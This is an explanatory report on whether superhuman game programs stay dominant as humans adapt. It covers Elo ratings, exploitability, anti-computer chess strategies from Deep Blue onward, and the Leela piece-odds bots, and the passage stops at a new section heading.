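# Do superhuman game-playing programs stay dominant once human opponents adapt?

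## What does it mean for a program to be superhuman, and for humans to adapt to it?

Computer programs now beat the strongest human players at chess, the board game Go, poker and several real-time video games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The poker program Libratus outplayed leading professionals in 2017, and in April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five bots, defeated OG, the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews most of these contests and the arguments over whether they were fair.

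After the famous matches, people could study the programs' games, sometimes play against copies at home, and in a few cases train other programs to attack them. If these efforts always narrowed the programs' lead, superior skill would be a capped edge, meaning an advantage that stops growing, or shrinks, because the opponent adapts or because chance limits what skill can achieve.

### Winning on average and being unbeatable

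"Superhuman" can mean either that a program wins clearly more than half the time against the best humans under stated conditions, or that no opponent can expect to beat it, whatever strategy they use. A match is evidence only for the first claim, because it samples just the few strategies that a few experts tried.

Researchers use "superhuman" both for programs that outperform humans on average and for programs that never do worse than humans. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for performance measured against top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) counts a Go program as "strongly superhuman" if it would win at least 90% of its games against the strongest living player. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) is far stricter because it requires a superhuman general intelligence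 to outperform a representative human in some games and never do worse than that human in any. Match records can support claims about average performance, so this report uses "superhuman" in that sense, which does not imply that a program is unbeatable.

Most celebrated matches had too few games to establish even the modest claim. A player exactly as good as Lee Sedol would have about a 19% chance of winning at least four of five games against him. ELF OpenGo, a later Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. As Wang and colleagues point out, this result shows with 95% confidence only that its true win rate was above about 83%. Much of the confidence that today's Go programs are far better than people comes from indirect comparisons, in which one program beat humans, a second beat the first, and so on.

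### What a rating measures

Those chains run on Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. For a lead of 400 points, it is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. A player can have an expected score of 0.76 by winning 76% of games and losing the rest, or by winning 52% and drawing 48%.

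The formula is an approximation. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table with a slightly different curve, which gives 0.76 and 0.92 for the same two gaps. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 real games between players exactly 400 points apart. The formula can't give a rating gap for a perfect score, because it reaches 1 only at an infinite lead, so FIDE uses a notional gap of 800 points.

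Wang and colleagues estimated the Elo rating of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when they studied it. They started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins over professionals and used games between programs to connect its strength to KataGo's. With a moderate amount of computation per move, KataGo rated roughly 4500, compared with 3845 for the top human. The Elo formula predicts that the best human player should score about 2 points in 100 games against it.

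That inference holds only if differences in strength add up, so that the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) explains that Elo ratings require this. Rock-paper-scissors breaks the rule completely, and the strategy video game StarCraft II breaks it in part. The paper also proves that Elo can mislead even when no players beat each other in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Carl 55% of the time, while Bob beats Carl 95% of the time. If everyone plays everyone equally often, Bob averages 1.40 points a round to Ann's 1.10, and Elo ranks him above her even though he loses to her more often than he wins. A rating summarises results against a particular pool of opponents, so a program can be rated 600 points above every human in its pool and still lose regularly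 to someone who plays in a way that nobody in the pool does.

### Best responses and exploitability

A program that cannot be beaten plays what game theory calls an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, however well they know it. If the rules favour one side, such as the player who moves first, "beat" means doing better than the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. Every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium strategy, though it may involve choosing moves at random.

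In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. A player who slightly favours rock might instead play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores +1 and a loss −1.

| Constant reply | Wins | Loses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |

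The best response to a particular, fixed opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it. Against the rock-lover, that is always playing paper. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Here the value is 0 and the rock-lover's worst case is −0.10, so its exploitability is 0.10. The rock-lover breaks even against a uniformly random opponent, so a long match between them would end about level and wouldn't show that only the rock-lover has a weakness.

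Exploiting an opponent can make a player exploitable too. A player who always chooses paper wins 0.10 a game from the opponent who favors rock, but would lose every game if that opponent noticed and switched to scissors. Equilibrium play avoids this risk, but it often wins less than it could against weak opponents. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) matched a near-perfect equilibrium strategy against a poorly trained learning program in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The equilibrium strategy won, but it won only 30% of what a best response could have.

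Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for the games people care about, because the calculation has to cover the whole game. It is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a poker variant with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go about 10^170. Researchers can instead train an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a failed attack is little evidence that a program has no serious weakness.

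Chess and Go raise a further difficulty because exploitability in these games is close to all-or-nothing. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, even though the first is obviously the better player. They suggest measuring how hard it is to find a winning line, for instance by how much training an attacker needs. The same approach works for human opponents, whose effort can be measured in hours of study and games lost along the way.

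### How search and self-play produce a strong program

A game-playing program searches by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, and its own replies to those, building a branching tree of possible continuations. The tree soon grows too large to finish, so an evaluation function scores each position where the search stops. Under the classical rule, minimax, the program picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006 and transformed computer Go, samples the tree instead of covering it and spends most of its effort on promising moves. Good evaluation can make up for searching fewer positions. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement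 Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the conventional chess engine Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Searching more positions also makes a program stronger. The usual measure is visits, the number of positions a program examines in its search before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same KataGo network plays like a weak professional with no search, ranks within the world's top 500 at 8 visits, and passes every human somewhere beyond 128.

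Modern programs learn their evaluation functions through self-play, which means training on games against copies or past versions of themselves. In KataGo, a neural network takes a position and estimates the probability of each possible next move and the chance of winning. The program plays itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimate of winning closer to how the game ended. The improved network makes the next round of search better, and the cycle repeats over a huge number of games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, describes this in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues as millions of tiny discoveries built on one another. He recalls that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over many generations, then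 dropped some of them in favour of its own. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on an equilibrium, but real training stops well short of that point and can leave weaknesses in positions that the program's own games seldom reach.

### Three ways a lead can erode

People may simply become better at the game, often by copying the machine. TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program of the early 1990s, chose a quieter play for certain opening rolls than experts then favoured. Later analysis supported this choice, and Canaan and colleagues report that it is now standard. This kind of improvement should help against every opponent, but it helps little against a very strong program. A player who trails by 600 rating points and gains 100 raises their expected score from about 3% to about 5%.

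An exploit is a repeatable way of beating a program through a specific weakness, without being the better player overall. Wang and colleagues look for a circular pattern of results, in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. The attacker may be a person or an adversarial policy, which is a program trained only to beat one target program and is often weak against everyone else. A player with a reliable exploit can go from having no hope of winning to being the favourite without improving in general skill, and can lose that advantage as soon as the developer fixes the weakness.

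The conditions of play may also change while both sides' skill stays the same. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, beat two professionals in private matches when it could see the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from both players. DeepMind then required it to move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to MaNa, one of the two professionals it had beaten. The loss may be due to the new restriction, to what MaNa had learned from the earlier games, or to luck, and one result is not enough to tell which. Chess players change the conditions on purpose when they play at odds, a handicap in which the stronger side starts with less material.

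Canaan and colleagues list many conditions that can favour one side of a contest, including what each side can see, how fast it can act, how much it has practised, what it knows about its opponent and how much computing power it has. They conclude that no contest between a human and a machine can be completely fair. That is probably right, but researchers can still tell whether people are gaining on a program in an unfair contest, as long as these conditions favour the same side to the same degree throughout.

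### What to ask of each case

What matters most is whether the program was frozen, meaning that its developers neither retrained nor repaired it while humans were learning to beat it. Freezing helps the challenger a great deal because, as Timbers and colleagues explain, fixing one player's strategy turns the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, where ordinary trial and error can work towards a best response. A weakness the challenger finds one day is still there the next. If people make no headway against a program that its developers improve every month, they may still have learned a great deal, but not fast enough to outpace the updates.

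It also matters how many tries opponents got, what incentive they had and how much access they had to the program. Lee Sedol had a strong incentive to win and received 170,000 dollars, but he had only five games in which to learn. Kasparov complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games before the 1997 match, whereas IBM's team had prepared openings with him in mind, though none of that preparation came up in play. At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues could run KataGo as often as they liked and query its neural network on any position they chose. Public play, a period in which outsiders can play the program repeatedly by open invitation or on a ranked ladder, falls in between. It brings in many people with unusual ideas and little to lose.

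Another question is whether the same opponents' results improved over time. An average over all opponents can hide this trend. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its competitive games during four days of public play in 2019, but one human team beat it ten times in a row during that period. A single match cannot show a trend, and a short series is not much better. In a game without draws, distinguishing a human score of 10% from a later score of 20% by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 games in each period. Few professionals have played a top program that often under fixed conditions.

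## Did human study ever close the gap with chess engines?

Strong players did close the gap with chess programs, known as engines, by studying them, and were still drawing serious matches against them as late as 2003. They did this mostly by steering games into positions that engines played badly. The method stopped winning matches around 2005, and since then no human has beaten a top engine in a match with equal material and normal time limits.

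### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, is a good example of a human adapting to an engine. He lost the opening game, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then studied Deep Blue's play, found weaknesses, and won three and drew two of the remaining five games, as Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recount in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Most observers thought his lead would have kept growing in a longer match.

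Before the 1997 rematch with Kasparov, IBM's team doubled Deep Blue's speed to about 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) estimates that a human player examines roughly two a second. The team also hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full time on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, and put much of its effort into the kinds of position that computers were known to play poorly. "He wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996," Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team recalls of Kasparov in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*.

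Kasparov prepared the standard anti-computer strategy of the time, which was to avoid early fights, manoeuvre slowly, wait for the computer to make positional mistakes, and make no tactical errors at the end. In game 1 he gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, reached an endgame that Deep Blue misplayed, and won. In game 2 he again aimed for a closed position, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room, but Deep Blue outplayed him. He resigned when he could have forced a draw by endless checks, which lay just beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search. The next three games were draws, and he lost the last in 19 moves after an opening mistake. He wrote afterwards that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 but had not worked in any later game.

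Deep Blue may have won without being the better player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. They also blamed his use of openings he didn't know well. This is a general risk of anti-computer play, because a player may have to enter unfamiliar positions to reach ones the engine handles badly. The rules also let IBM modify the program between games, so Kasparov had to adapt to an opponent that could change during the match. He asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine.

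### Why closed positions and fortresses worked

Engines of that period searched to a limited depth and scored positions with an evaluation function that programmers wrote by hand. The function added up the pieces, at roughly 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a bishop or knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then made smaller adjustments for factors such as king safety and pawn structure. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), Deep Blue's designers, also stress search extensions, which follow selected lines beyond the normal depth. These methods made engines very strong in sharp positions with many captures and checks.

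Extra computing speed helped engines much less against slow plans. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Even with ideal pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, each extra half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the work by about 6 (√35). Doubling a computer's speed therefore adds only about 0.4 of a half-move to its search. An engine that searched 12 half-moves ahead could not detect that its pawn structure would lose 20 moves later unless its evaluation function already penalised that structure. So human players locked the pawns, kept captures to a minimum and built up their attack in small steps. By the time the engine's search reached the threat, it could be too late to stop it.

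The same blind spot let people save games when they were far behind on material. A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely, although the engine scores it as winning for the stronger side. Suppose an engine has won two rooks for two bishops, which puts it 4 points ahead on material, but locked pawns keep its rooks out. Every position the search reaches still includes that 4-point lead, so every quiet move scores about +4 and the engine shuffles its pieces back and forth.

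Meanwhile, the game is moving toward a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim one once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The engine's search eventually reaches that draw and scores it 0. A pawn move would restart the count and keep the engine, say, 3 points ahead on material, so the engine chooses the pawn move. But that move can open the lines that the opponent needs, and the engine may then lose a game it could safely have drawn.

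Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, won almost exactly like this in a 2008 blitz game against Rybka, then the top engine. Each side had three minutes, with no added time. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura deliberately let the engine gain space and block the position rather than punish its weak opening, then gave up both his rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka could not get through. As the fifty-move draw approached, it pushed a pawn, a serious error, and later missed a chance to hold the game with a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and checkmated Rybka after 271 moves.

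Time pressure played a large part in this. Rybka had three minutes for 271 moves, less than 0.7 seconds a move, which was far too little to search at its usual depth. Repetition mattered too. Copeland, who watched many such games live, recalls that masters found these methods by trial and error against an engine that kept making the same strategic mistakes, though he admits his memory is a little shaky.

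*More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays a reader's report that Nakamura drew very fast games against a computer by giving up a piece or two for a blockade. The computer's online rating was 3600 and Nakamura's was 3300. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 300 points lower has an expected score of only 0.15 per game, so each draw, worth half a point, was more than three times his expected score. He was exploiting one flaw in the computer's evaluation, and nothing in the account suggests that he had become the stronger player overall.

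### The last serious matches

Human players prepared far more thoroughly for the slow matches of 2002 and 2003 than Kasparov had been able to in 1997. The organisers of Vladimir Kramnik's 2002 match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain froze the program and gave Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, a copy to practise against for several months beforehand. He won games 2 and 3 by playing quietly for long-term advantages. He lost game 5 to a blunder and game 6 after giving up a piece for an attack, the kind of play engines defend against best. The match was drawn, as were both of Kasparov's matches against programs in 2003.

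| Year | Match | Human score | Human wins | Draws | Human losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov–Deep Blue | 4–2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1997 | Kasparov–Deep Blue | 2½–3½ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2002 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2003 | Kasparov–Deep Junior | 3–3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2003 | Kasparov–X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2005 | Adams–Hydra | ½–5½ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2006 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

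In the 18 games of 2002 and 2003, humans won four, lost four and drew ten. In the 12 games of 2005 and 2006, they won none and lost seven.

The most lopsided result is poor evidence about adaptation, though. Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, faced Hydra, which ran on special-purpose hardware. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the grandmaster John Nunn points out that Adams could not have a copy of Hydra to study, whereas Kramnik had a copy of the program he played. The chess writer Mig Greengard adds that Adams tried to play "normal" chess with no apparent special preparation. Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* took the result as proof that computers now played better chess than people. That may well be right, but the match doesn't show much about what a well-prepared opponent could have done.

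Kramnik's second match against Deep Fritz, in Bonn in 2006, is a better test because he faced a later version of the same program. He again had a copy beforehand, this time for about six weeks, and the organisers allowed only limited changes to the program's opening moves during the match. He steered the first five games into quiet positions but won none of them. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Deep Fritz was highly skilled in those positions, and that even near-perfect play brought Kramnik only draws. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) confirms that the computer finished with four points.

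That score somewhat overstates Deep Fritz's advantage. According to ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006), Kramnik came close to winning game 2 before the engine equalised, and he then overlooked a checkmate in one move in a clearly drawn position. Without that oversight, he would have gone into the last game with the match level. Instead he had to play for a win, chose a more aggressive opening, and lost.

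Engines also won two team events in Bilbao, beating three grandmasters by 8½ to 3½ in 2004 and three former FIDE world champions by 8 to 4 in 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in the second event, on 21 November 2005, is the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. After Kramnik's defeat, Shahade (2006) suggested in *Fritz Wins Match 4:2* that slower games or longer matches might even the chances somewhat. The idea was reasonable, but no major matches at equal material followed.

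### General strength and particular repairs

Engines improved partly through greater speed, but also because programmers made the search more selective and the evaluation more accurate. The Deep Fritz of 2006 ran on an ordinary computer and examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 ran on a mobile phone at under 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. It scored nine wins and a draw in a tournament in Buenos Aires, with a grandmaster-level performance rating of 2898, though its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov.

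Those changes helped engines in every kind of position, which probably hurt human players more than the repair of any one weakness did. To beat an engine with a slow plan, a player has to reach a suitable position and then avoid serious mistakes for hours. As engines improved, they reached fewer bad positions and punished more mistakes. Greengard noticed that Adams lost repeatedly without blundering. Hydra kept the positions balanced and won by avoiding errors. Nunn had expected Adams to do better, and he concluded that with enough computing power an engine could also play quiet, semi-closed positions very well.

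Neural networks arrived too late to explain why humans stopped winning. AlphaZero appeared in 2017, twelve years after Ponomariov's win, and Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, added a neural evaluation in 2020. Networks could, however, close particular gaps in an engine's evaluation. A hand-written function counts an extra rook at nearly full value unless somebody writes a rule for blocked positions. A network trained on the results of finished games can learn that the extra rook seldom wins in such positions and lower the score.

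The early networks had not fully learned this. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* covers a match between Tang, a grandmaster known for very fast chess, and an early version of Leela, a self-taught engine. Tang drew three of their eight one-minute games, each time by building a fortress and waiting for the fifty-move rule. Over all 44 games he scored 4 points, from six draws and one win. The win came in a game with 15 seconds a side, after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move that lost its queen. The old weakness still allowed some draws in fast games, but it did not change the outcome of the match. It is hard to tell how much of it remains in current engines, because strong players now seldom play them in public without a material handicap.

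### Human-engine teams

Kasparov also responded to the engines by introducing "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine before choosing a move. Later "freestyle" events allowed teams. For a time, humans with engines were stronger than a top engine alone. Greengard notes that people with laptops beat Hydra badly in a freestyle tournament before Hydra crushed Adams. Combining the two made sense while engines had strategic blind spots, because the human could supply the long-term plan while the laptop checked the tactics.

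By 2014 that advantage had disappeared, at least when the team's engine was the weaker one. Klein's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports a match in which Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish with help from an older version of Rybka on a 2008 laptop. Stockfish was rated about 200 points above that Rybka and ran on much faster hardware, but played without an opening library or endgame tables. Nakamura drew one game and lost the other.

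By the Elo formula, a player 200 points behind should score 0.48 points in two games, so the world's fifth-best player and Rybka together scored about what Rybka might have scored alone. Two games are too few to establish that he added nothing, and the slower laptop probably made the true gap wider than 200 points. In the game he lost, he had shut down the lines of attack and seemed to be heading for another fifty-move draw. Then, on move 115, he pushed a pawn because Rybka's analysis showed White about to gain an advantage of nearly a pawn. The push left holes around his king, he could not rebuild a fortress, and he resigned on move 147. Rybka had opened up a blocked position in much the same way when he beat it six years earlier.

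Another grandmaster, Daniel Naroditsky, had scored only half a point in an earlier match of this type. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a first-hand account of such a match, the writer, a grandmaster, says that beforehand he was pessimistic about winning but practically sure that he and Rybka would be hard to beat.

### What study did for human play, and the gap today

Grandmasters now prepare their openings and check their own games with engines, which has very likely made them better. Ratings are a poor measure of how much better, because they are relative. If everyone learns from the same engines, ratings can stay flat while the quality of play rises. Kasparov was rated 2820 before the 1997 match, his highest rating up to then. In 2026 Nakamura ranked second in the world with 2792. Those figures are compatible with a large improvement in human chess or with almost none.

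Engines have clearly improved more than human players. The statistician Jeff Sonas, writing in ChessBase's report on the Adams match, estimated Hydra's performance at about 2850 after allowing for how few games it had played. Nine years later, Stockfish was rated above 3200, according to Klein. By 2025, public testing lists rated the best engines at roughly 3600, some 800 points above the top humans. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the human would score one point in 100 games, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

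The 800-point gap is a rough estimate. Engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, and the serious matches that link their rating scale to the human one are about twenty years old. Small errors in that link carry through to every later rating. The formula also doesn't account for a human who plays only to lock the position and draw. Such a player might score several times the predicted one point and still have almost no chance of winning a match.

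## How much material can a chess engine give away, and do players learn to beat it?

Even substantial learning can be hard to detect in games without a handicap, because a gain of 100 rating points barely changes the score of a player who trails by 800. If a handicap makes the match even, the same gain raises the player's score from 50% to 64%.

Since early 2024, volunteers associated with Leela Chess Zero, the open-source project behind the self-taught engine Leela, have run bots on the website Lichess that start each game without a knight, a rook, a queen or some combination of pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bots had played 1,002,197 games by 6 December 2025, about 70% of them at queen odds. It also estimates that a fair handicap in slow tournament games is a knight against a grandmaster rated about 2600, and a rook against an international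 master (the title below grandmaster) rated about 2400. In three-minute games, Leela can give a rook to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and still win most of the time. Some regular opponents have learned to do better, but their gains look small compared with the bots' gains from upgrades and people's gains from extra thinking time.

### How a bot plays when it starts a piece down

An ordinary engine is poorly suited to odds games because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will always find the best reply. With a knight missing, every continuation loses against best replies, so the engine has little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one and may accept exchanges that help its opponent. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, tunes the odds bots and runs most of them on his home computers. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that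 exchanges hurt the side with less material because they worsen the ratio, and being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, writes that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds.

The first Leela odds bot used a normal Leela network with "contempt", a setting that scores positions as if the opponent were the weaker player. This favours positions with many pieces and unresolved threats, even when a simpler move is objectively better. Sadler (2024) notes in *GM David Navara* that the bot, already a knight down, often gave up a couple of pawns to maintain the tension. The method worked less well at larger handicaps, probably because the network had learned from games with full sets of pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network tended to play as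 if missing bishops were still on the board and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses.

In autumn 2024, the developers switched to networks fine-tuned for odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on knight-odds games between the older bot and an engine that imitates strong human play. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Kolby Mcgowan, another contributor, says in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns good odds play for one colour and human play for the other, which lets the search look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

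Beyond a certain point, more search still made the bots worse. As a normal search goes deeper, it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so it finds the refutation of each trap and stops setting traps. The bots began using Joshi's method, search-contempt, in late February 2025. After a set number of visits to any position where the human is to move, the search freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply. Later visits follow those proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. The bot's own moves still get a full search.

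Suppose the opponent can answer a trap with a natural reply, which leaves the bot with a 60% chance of winning, or a difficult one, which leaves it with 5%. If the search tries the natural reply in 7 of its first 10 visits and the difficult one in the other 3, freezing those proportions gives the trap a value of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5%, or 43.5%. A normal search would keep shifting visits to the difficult reply until the trap's value fell towards 5%, and would then prefer a quiet move worth 20%. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

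| Positions searched per move | Wins with normal search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

These bots approximate a best response to typical human play, even when that means making objectively unsound moves. In principle, this makes them vulnerable to anyone who plays differently from the humans in the model.

### The matches

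In the time limits below, 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the game, plus two seconds added per move. Leela moves within a second or two even when its opponent has an hour.

| Date | Human side | Odds | Human time limit | Human wins | Draws | Human losses | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 17% |
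| Dec 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10+5 at first, mostly 3+2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 32% |
| Jan 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| Jan 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 32% |
| Feb–Dec 2025 | Top-50 grandmasters | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 9 | 11 | 39 | 25% |
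| Nov 2025 | Jerusalem club players | Rook | 90+30 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 29% |

Preparation contributed a lot to Navara's win. Sadler reports that Navara played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and gave himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses, and watch the clock. Navara won the first two games easily, then shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance. Both his losses came after that change.

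Lenderman's match was unofficial, but it was the first sign of how much the fine-tuned network had changed. According to Marcogio9, the best earlier engine result against grandmasters at knight odds and similar speeds was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses. Liang then lost a first-to-six-wins match. He could ask for a new time limit after every two games, according to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

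Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, was rated 2473 when he played Leela Knight Odds in the first knight-odds match at classical speed. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's account. Benjamin won the first two games and took the match 4½ to 3½. After the first day, the developers raised the bot's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move. Benjamin scored 2½ out of 3 before the change and 2 out of 5 after it, though Kaufman accepted that this could be a coincidence.

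Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, recounts that Nakamura planned to play three games against LeelaKnightOdds at knight odds. He won the first, lost the next two, and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but didn't get one. His score of 12.5% was still well above the 4% that other top-50 players had scored against the same version in 80 games, none of which they won. Rook odds helped him much less than he had expected. He also drew a match at queen odds with very short time limits.

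Under the Elo formula, scoring a fraction s of the points implies a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). In rook-odds blitz against the top-50 grandmasters, Leela scored 44½ out of 59 (75.4%), which implies a lead of about 195 points. Its opponents averaged 2714, so it performed at about 2909 without the rook. In Jerusalem it scored 22 out of 31 (71.0%) against players who averaged 2166, a lead of about 155 points and a performance of about 2321.

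### What upgrades and thinking time were worth

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives separate scores for their games at 3+2. Navara scored 4½ out of 6, which puts him about 190 points ahead of the bot. Liang scored 2 out of 10, which puts him about 240 points behind it. That is a swing of about 430 points in nine months. The new network is the obvious explanation, but the samples are tiny and Navara's preparation may account for part of the difference.

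The upgrades continued. Joshi reports that search-contempt added about 150 Elo against humans online. The bots moved to a faster graphics card between Nakamura's knight-odds and rook-odds matches. Kaufman credits a larger queen-odds network, introduced in December 2025, with about 50 Elo in tests against other bots. An early Leela Chess Zero post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, rated the bot that gives a queen for a knight at about 2250 on the Lichess scale in rapid games. By March 2026 Kaufman thought 2800 was fair for it in blitz, although some of that difference comes from the faster games. Because the bots were getting stronger, a player whose results against them held steady was probably improving.

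Thinking time matters at least as much. The bot's search limit doesn't depend on how long the human has, so a slower game helps only the human. Leela Chess Zero compares the 2909 performance in blitz with the 2321 in Jerusalem and concludes that the longer time limit is worth about 600 Elo to people at rook odds, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess.

The 600-point gap may be somewhat too high. No player appears in both groups, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers or students whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Underrated opponents would make the bot's slow-game performance look worse than it was. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, the bot performed at 2417, which would cut the gap to about 490.

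Another estimate is close to 600 Elo. Kaufman, answering questions in the same thread as Guier (2025), estimates that tripling a player's time adds roughly 200 Elo. Over 60 moves, a player gets 5 minutes at 3+2 and 120 minutes at 90+30. That is 24 times as long, or about 2.9 triplings, which would add about 580 Elo. Both estimates come from inside the project, though, so they aren't really independent.

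Liang did better when he had more time. In ten games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, he won none and lost six. In four games at slower limits, he won one and drew three. But Lenderman lost 14 of 18 games with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, so extra time alone is not enough to keep a grandmaster from losing.

The Jerusalem games suggest that people use the time to work out complications and avoid mistakes. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on an engine's analysis. No human won a game in Jerusalem with less than 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot's wins came from deep complications that players of this level can usually work out if they have enough time. Humans tended to lose by making one serious mistake, which made the game close, and then a series of smaller ones.

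### Did regular opponents improve?

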